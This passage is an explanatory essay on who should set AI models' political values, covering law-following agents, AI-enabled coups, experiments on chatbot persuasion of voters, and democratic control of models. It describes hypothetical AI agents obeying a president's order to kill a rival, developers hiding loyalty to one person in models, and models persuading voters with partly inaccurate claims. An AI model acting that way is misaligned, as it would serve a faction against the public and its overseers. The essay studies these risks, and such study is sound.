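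O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate source of values than a developer's own ethics. In the United States, a new law usually needs the approval of two chambers and the president, who answer to different electorates. Courts settle disputes about its meaning and can strike it down if it violates the constitution. People broadly agree on where to find the law but have no comparable way to settle moral disagreements.

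Elections would still change how a law-following agent behaves, but only through legislation. Suppose a newly elected Congress raises the minimum wage. An agent that runs a company's payroll must start paying the new rate on the day the law takes effect, not on election night. It does not have to tell employees that the increase is a good idea.

The law doesn't specify whether a chatbot should favour higher taxes, so a developer would still need an even-handed default for such questions. Legality can also be too low a standard. A model that refused only unlawful orders would not have upheld the stricter limits that Anthropic insisted on in its dispute with the Pentagon. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents may need constraints beyond obeying the law.

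It is also unclear whose interpretation of the law an agent should follow. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If agents had to accept those interpretations, a president could get an illegal order carried out by having a government lawyer call it legal. Agents could instead predict what a court would decide, but some disputes about presidential power never reach a court. A single judge's ruling could also change the behaviour of every agent at once, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

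The proposal works worst where the laws are repressive. China's rules on political content are law, so an agent that followed them rigorously would help enforce censorship.

### Loyalty to an office-holder

A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs help from soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. AI agents loyal to the leader would weaken this check. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing in the polls orders a team of military hacking agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents take control of the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused, told a journalist or worried about going to prison.

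The danger extends to ordinary officials. In another of their examples, a prison warden punishes a rude prisoner by secretly withholding medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI agent runs the prison, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a "person" under that law and the state may be immune.

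In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group take power. A head of government could openly deploy systems loyal to one person, a developer could hide such loyalty in systems that appear to serve everyone, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Retraining models after every election could make hidden loyalty easier to build in, because it would give officials or their allies a regular chance to influence the weights.

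However, a model can share a party's opinions without being loyal to its leaders. A model that favours low taxes could still refuse a conservative president's order to falsify a vote count, so the danger of a coup is a weak objection to a slight political lean on economic policy.

The distinction does not hold for questions about the leader's own power. Whether a president may ignore a court ruling, send troops into cities or remove election officials is a matter of political opinion, but a model's answer also affects which orders it would consider lawful. A model trained to share the president's views on these questions would be less likely to refuse orders to do these things. A developer who followed election results would therefore have to exclude such questions from the training, and check that training on other subjects had not changed the model's answers to them.

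O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents to pass a test of whether they obey the law before doing sensitive government work. Congress could also invalidate official actions taken by untested agents. The researchers are sceptical of banning AI agents from government altogether, since agents could improve public services and the government may need trusted AI to monitor other AI. A suitable test would have to include illegal orders from both parties, because a partisan model might refuse only one side's.

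### How much models can persuade

A government that shapes a model may also influence the voters who decide whether that government stays in office. How serious this feedback loop is depends on how much a conversation with a model can change people's votes.

In an early experiment by Potter and colleagues in 2024, voting intentions moved up to two points toward Biden. According to CHAI, the researchers told the models only to discuss politics and include their "own subjective thoughts", not to persuade anyone. The shift appeared among people of all political orientations. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but the experiment is still useful evidence about the effect of a model's default lean.

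Later experiments were much larger and told the models to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for about nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. A month later, the researchers contacted people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

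The researchers also measured what made models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Open models with a reward model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, compared with a general instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
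| Ten times as much computing power for pretraining | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

A government with influence over post-training could therefore make a model considerably more persuasive without building a larger one, and so could its opponents. With the reward model, the small Llama 3.1 8B moved opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

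More persuasive models made more factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. With that combination, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing. So requiring models to be accurate would not stop a government from using them to persuade people.

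Another team, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. More than 5,800 people took part, and 500 others discussed a local ballot measure in the United States, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both teams' work.

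PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that conversations of about six minutes in the American experiment moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers usually find for video advertisements. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warn that gaps in a model's knowledge can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when it has instructions to be truthful. A government could therefore benefit from a model's errors without instructing it to lie.

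### From an experiment to an election result

A four-point change on a scale of support doesn't necessarily mean a four-point change in votes, because someone who moves from 30 to 34 out of 100 on support for Harris probably still votes for Trump. Potter and colleagues measured voting intentions, so their figure is easier to compare with an election.

If a conversation makes a fraction *s* of people switch from one candidate to the other, the lead changes by twice that amount, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The effect on an election also depends on *e*, the share of voters who have such conversations, and *r*, the share of the effect that lasts until they vote:

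change in the lead = 2 × *s* × *e* × *r*

Suppose *s* is 2%, the highest figure from Potter and colleagues, and 10% of voters have such a conversation. Suppose 40% of the effect lasts, as in the British follow-up after a month. The lead then changes by 2 × 2% × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.16 percentage points. Trump's lead in the 2024 popular vote was about 1.5 points, roughly nine times as large. Even if every voter had such a conversation, the lead would change by 1.6 points, barely enough to reverse the result.

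Some elections are much closer. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. A 0.16-point change there would have been about 9,500 votes. An effect this small would rarely decide an election, but it could decide a very close one.

The real effect could be smaller than in this example. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a model. People in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the model would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia cautions that the results may not apply to real campaigns. Voters also hear from friends, journalists and opposing campaigns, and Anthropic's figures suggest that they rarely ask a chatbot whom to vote for.

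The effect could also be larger, because people may use the same chatbot every day for years, while the experiments tested brief conversations. People may also be less careful when they don't expect persuasion, and Korver and colleagues' results suggest they may not notice it. None of these experiments followed people who used a slanted model over a whole election campaign.

Influence on voters is not always harmful, since they should be able to learn things that change their vote. CHAI points out that a model trained to leave voting intentions unchanged might hide good arguments or even lie to stop people from changing their minds. The feedback argument is about a government choosing what voters learn to help its own re-election.

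The advantage also depends on how the model follows elections. If it adopts the winner's views, a party that won by one vote gets the full benefit of the slant at the next election. In the example above, a government that would otherwise lose by 0.1 points could stay in power and keep the same advantage for the following election. Under vote-share matching, the slant would shrink with the winner's lead. If a 14-point lead gave a party a 0.16-point benefit at the next election, a 1.5-point lead would give it less than 0.02 points. Governments would then get almost no help after close elections, when they would need it most.

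### The case for elected governments

Supporters of government control can turn many of these arguments against the companies. O'Keefe and colleagues, who do not advocate partisan models, accept that AI developers are a "very narrow slice of the global population". Voters did not elect these developers and cannot remove them. Companies also have an interest in who wins elections, because the winners will regulate them. If a model's political lean can change votes, the feedback between models and elections already exists, and a few executives control it.

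Companies have also struggled to share this power voluntarily. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, described an attempt to give outsiders some oversight at Google. After two years of preparation, Google announced an ethics board with nine independent members and no legal power to block a technology. Critics campaigned against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her remarks about gay and transgender people. Several members left, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman said Google then lost interest in his plan to turn DeepMind into a company with a legal duty to consider the wider public.

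An elected government at least answers to voters and courts. It can also resist foreign governments, which influence users through models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Conservatives in particular have reason to doubt that companies will correct a left-wing lean on their own, because GPT-5.5 still leaned left in 2026 after OpenAI promised objectivity.

The companies also cannot claim that their defaults are neutral. CHAI explains that a text can mislead readers without containing a false statement, for example by leaving out important facts or presenting unusual cases as typical. Someone has to decide what to include, and if every default reflects someone's values, it seems better for an elected official to make that decision.

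Governments are also entitled to choose what they buy. No company has a right to a public contract, and an agency that runs veterans' hospitals can reasonably require its chatbot to explain benefits according to official policy.

This is a strong case, and its last point is correct for a government's own tools. It is weaker for models the public uses. A user who dislikes Grok's politics can switch to Claude or Gemini, but a rule that applied to every model would leave that user no alternative. The choice between companies is narrower than it looks, though, because most of their models lean the same way.

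Some defaults are fairer than others even if none is completely neutral, so the lack of perfect neutrality is no reason to let the party in power set a model's values. Outsiders can measure part of the difference in fairness by asking people on both sides whether an answer represents them.

A legislature could also make companies more accountable without choosing their models' opinions. It could require them to publish system prompts, let independent researchers test new versions, and tell users when a model's political instructions change. In the United States, such requirements might face First Amendment challenges, but they would be easier to defend than a law prescribing an ideology. Voters would then have some control over how companies decide their models' political views, without the party in government making those decisions itself.

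### Public deliberation

A company or government could instead ask a representative group of citizens to discuss how models should answer political questions. In 2023, OpenAI invited proposals for doing this, though the results would not bind the company. One of its sample questions was whether an AI should by default reflect a typical person in the world, in the user's country or in the user's demographic group.

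Henry Farrell, a political scientist who wrote the Knight Institute essay on AI and democracy with Hahrie Han, criticises this approach in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. He draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who distinguished between resembling the public and having authority to act for it. A well-chosen panel can reveal what people would think after a serious discussion. But the public has not authorised the panel to decide anything, cannot hold it to account, and may not hear its conclusions until after it has disbanded. The company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. Farrell observes that companies tend to ask about awkward issues they would rather not decide themselves, and not about who approves new models or who gets the money.

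A panel can have more authority if elected institutions take part. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters approved the change. Countries could also hold referendums on a few general principles for chatbots, such as whether public chatbots must treat the main parties equally. A panel could then apply those principles to difficult cases and publish its reasons.

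Such a panel would need protection from the party in government. If ministers chose its members or could replace them after an election, the panel would become another way for the winning party to set the model's values.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that developers need to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than discover the true morality. Gabriel suggests looking for values that already have wide support across cultures, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or combining everyone's views through a fair procedure such as voting.

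Human rights are the best candidate for widely shared values. They would rule out a model that hides a massacre or helps a government persecute its critics. But people who support human rights still disagree about abortion and taxes, so human rights cannot settle most of the questions where models lean left or right.

The second approach, from the philosopher John Rawls, gives clearer guidance on elections. Under it, you choose a rule for models without knowing your own political views or which party will win. If the rule were that models adopt the winner's views, you could spend years with an assistant that argued against you whenever you asked about politics, and you might belong to a minority that never wins. Most people would have good reason to reject it.

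They might still disagree about the alternative. If a party has the support of 10% of voters, vote-share matching gives its supporters about a tenth of the influence over the model. Stray's rule of equal approval counts them as much as the supporters of a party five times as large. Someone who worried about being in a small minority might prefer equal approval. Others might prefer vote shares because they worry that equal approval would let tiny groups block good answers.

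Gabriel's third approach, a fair procedure for combining views, could use surveys on each issue instead of election results. But following the majority on each issue could still leave the same minority losing every time, like the Muslims in Masley's town.

It also matters who does the reasoning. An employee who decides alone what conservatives and liberals would accept as fair may drift toward his or her own opinions, as the trustee models did in Fulay and colleagues' experiment. A citizens' panel would have an advantage because its conservative and liberal members could speak for themselves.
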